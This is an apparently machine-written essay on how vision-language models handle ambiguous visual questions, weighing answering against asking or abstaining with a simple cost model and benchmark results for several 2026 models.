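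Errors like these weaken the case for listing. If listing lowered the chance that the relevant answer is correct from 0.9 to 0.7, the value of listing two answers in the first column of the earlier table would drop from 0.70 to 0.30, below the 0.60 for asking. The real effect may be smaller, since a mistake about one bus doesn't matter to someone who wanted to know about the other.

### Inference or overconfidence?

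When a hot dog fills the picture, *AQuA* considers it good judgement to assume that "this" in the question means the hot dog. But Testoni and colleagues, whose tests showed that models favour large and central objects, regard that tendency as a cause of overconfident answers.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the datasets contain different kinds of pictures. RACQUET's questions were written to avoid objects that stood out, while every level 1 photograph in AQuA has one dominant object. People nearly always chose to answer directly at level 1 and nearly always acknowledged the ambiguity in RACQUET. Both results fit the idea that a dominant object makes one reading much more likely, whereas one bus being slightly larger than another hardly does.

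The harder cases lie in between. AQuA includes the question "What color is this?" about a photograph of a horse among rocks and grass under the sky. The trained model gave the horse's colour. Jang and Kim count this answer as an error because "this" could refer to several things, but many people would surely assume it meant the horse.

Saliency is evidence about p, the chance that the user means the most likely reading, but it is weaker evidence when the photographer is blind. A blind user might be holding a bottle at the edge of the frame while a cereal box fills the middle, and a model that learned the AQuA rule would answer about the box.

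The clicks Madinei and colleagues collected could help measure this. Researchers could check how often the object a person had in mind was the largest or most central one, and how quickly that share rises as the object becomes more dominant. Blind photographers would need a separate study.

Even a sensible inference can be wrong, so it helps to name the chosen object. Answering "The horse is brown" instead of "Brown" takes only three more words and can help the user notice a wrong guess. Suppose p is 0.8, with q = 0.9, L = 1 and c = d = 0.2 as before. If the user cannot notice a wrong guess, the benefit of asking is 0.36, and the model should ask. If the reply names the object and the user then catches 90% of misunderstandings, the benefit of asking falls to about 0.07, and answering at once is better.

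Even with those corrections, if L is 9, the benefit of asking is about 0.22, slightly more than the penalty for asking. So the model could reasonably assume that "this" means the horse and still ask which of two medicine bottles the user means, even if one bottle is more prominent.

### Tests of recent models

No published test of ambiguous visual questions appears to cover the strongest models available in December 2026. The closest is *Seeing Is Not Enough* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 457 ambiguous questions about MS COCO photographs. A typical question is "What color is the car?" about a picture of several cars in different colours.

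By default, the models gave a single answer to between 95.8% and 100% of these questions. The researchers then tried three kinds of help. They told the models to list the possible objects before answering, or marked the objects on the image, or marked them and also told the models to inspect the candidates, judge whether only one fitted, and then decide how to reply. The table gives the share of replies that listed several answers or asked for clarification:

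| Model | No help | List objects first | Marked image | Marked image and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 45.1% | 0.7% | 88.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.0% | 89.0% | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 3.5% | 44.7% | 9.8% | 91.0% |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.0% | 37.0% | 5.0% | 87.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

With the marked image and the steps, all five models still handled at least 99% of the clear questions correctly, so they hadn't started asking every time. For four of the models, the marks made little difference without the steps. The models could often see the other cars but didn't treat them as a reason to change their reply. A developer could include steps like these in an assistant's standing instructions, though this would slow each reply.

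Gemini 3.1 Pro's 3% is far below the 79% of replies in which it mentioned several objects in Wang and colleagues' scenes of plain shapes. The questions and scoring differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that success with simple scenes doesn't carry over to photographs. Dai and colleagues also seem to count a reply such as "The car on the left is red" as committing to a single answer, although such a reply could help the user notice a mistake.

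Newer results on abstention come from *Seeing in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models on 994 questions about real indoor scenes, such as how far apart two objects are. A model starts from one view and moves around by requesting others. For some questions, the researchers removed every view of an object, so the right reply is that the answer can't be determined. Each object is the only one of its kind in the scene, so the test measures abstention without referential ambiguity.

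| Model | Answerable questions attempted | Score on those | Unanswerable questions declined | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 79.2% | 0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.4% | 81.5% | 33.3% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 60.8% | 87.1% | 84.1% | 55.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score of any model and never declined an unanswerable question. GPT-6.1 Terra declined most of the unanswerable questions, but also declined many questions it could have answered by exploring further. Liu and colleagues note that their overall score rewards guessing, because a wrong answer is not penalized and declining an answerable question gets no credit.

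The figures imply that only about 7% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model loses little by ignoring that possibility. If partial credit for distances is treated as a share of correct answers, Claude Opus 5.5 would be right on about 74% of all questions and wrong on 26%, while GPT-6.1 Terra would be right on 49% and wrong on 8%. If a wrong answer scores −L, as in the cost model, and declining scores 0, GPT-6.1 Terra would do better once L exceeded about 1.4. For a wrong distance, L may be lower than that when someone is choosing where to put a sofa, but it could be far higher when a blind person is trying to avoid a step.
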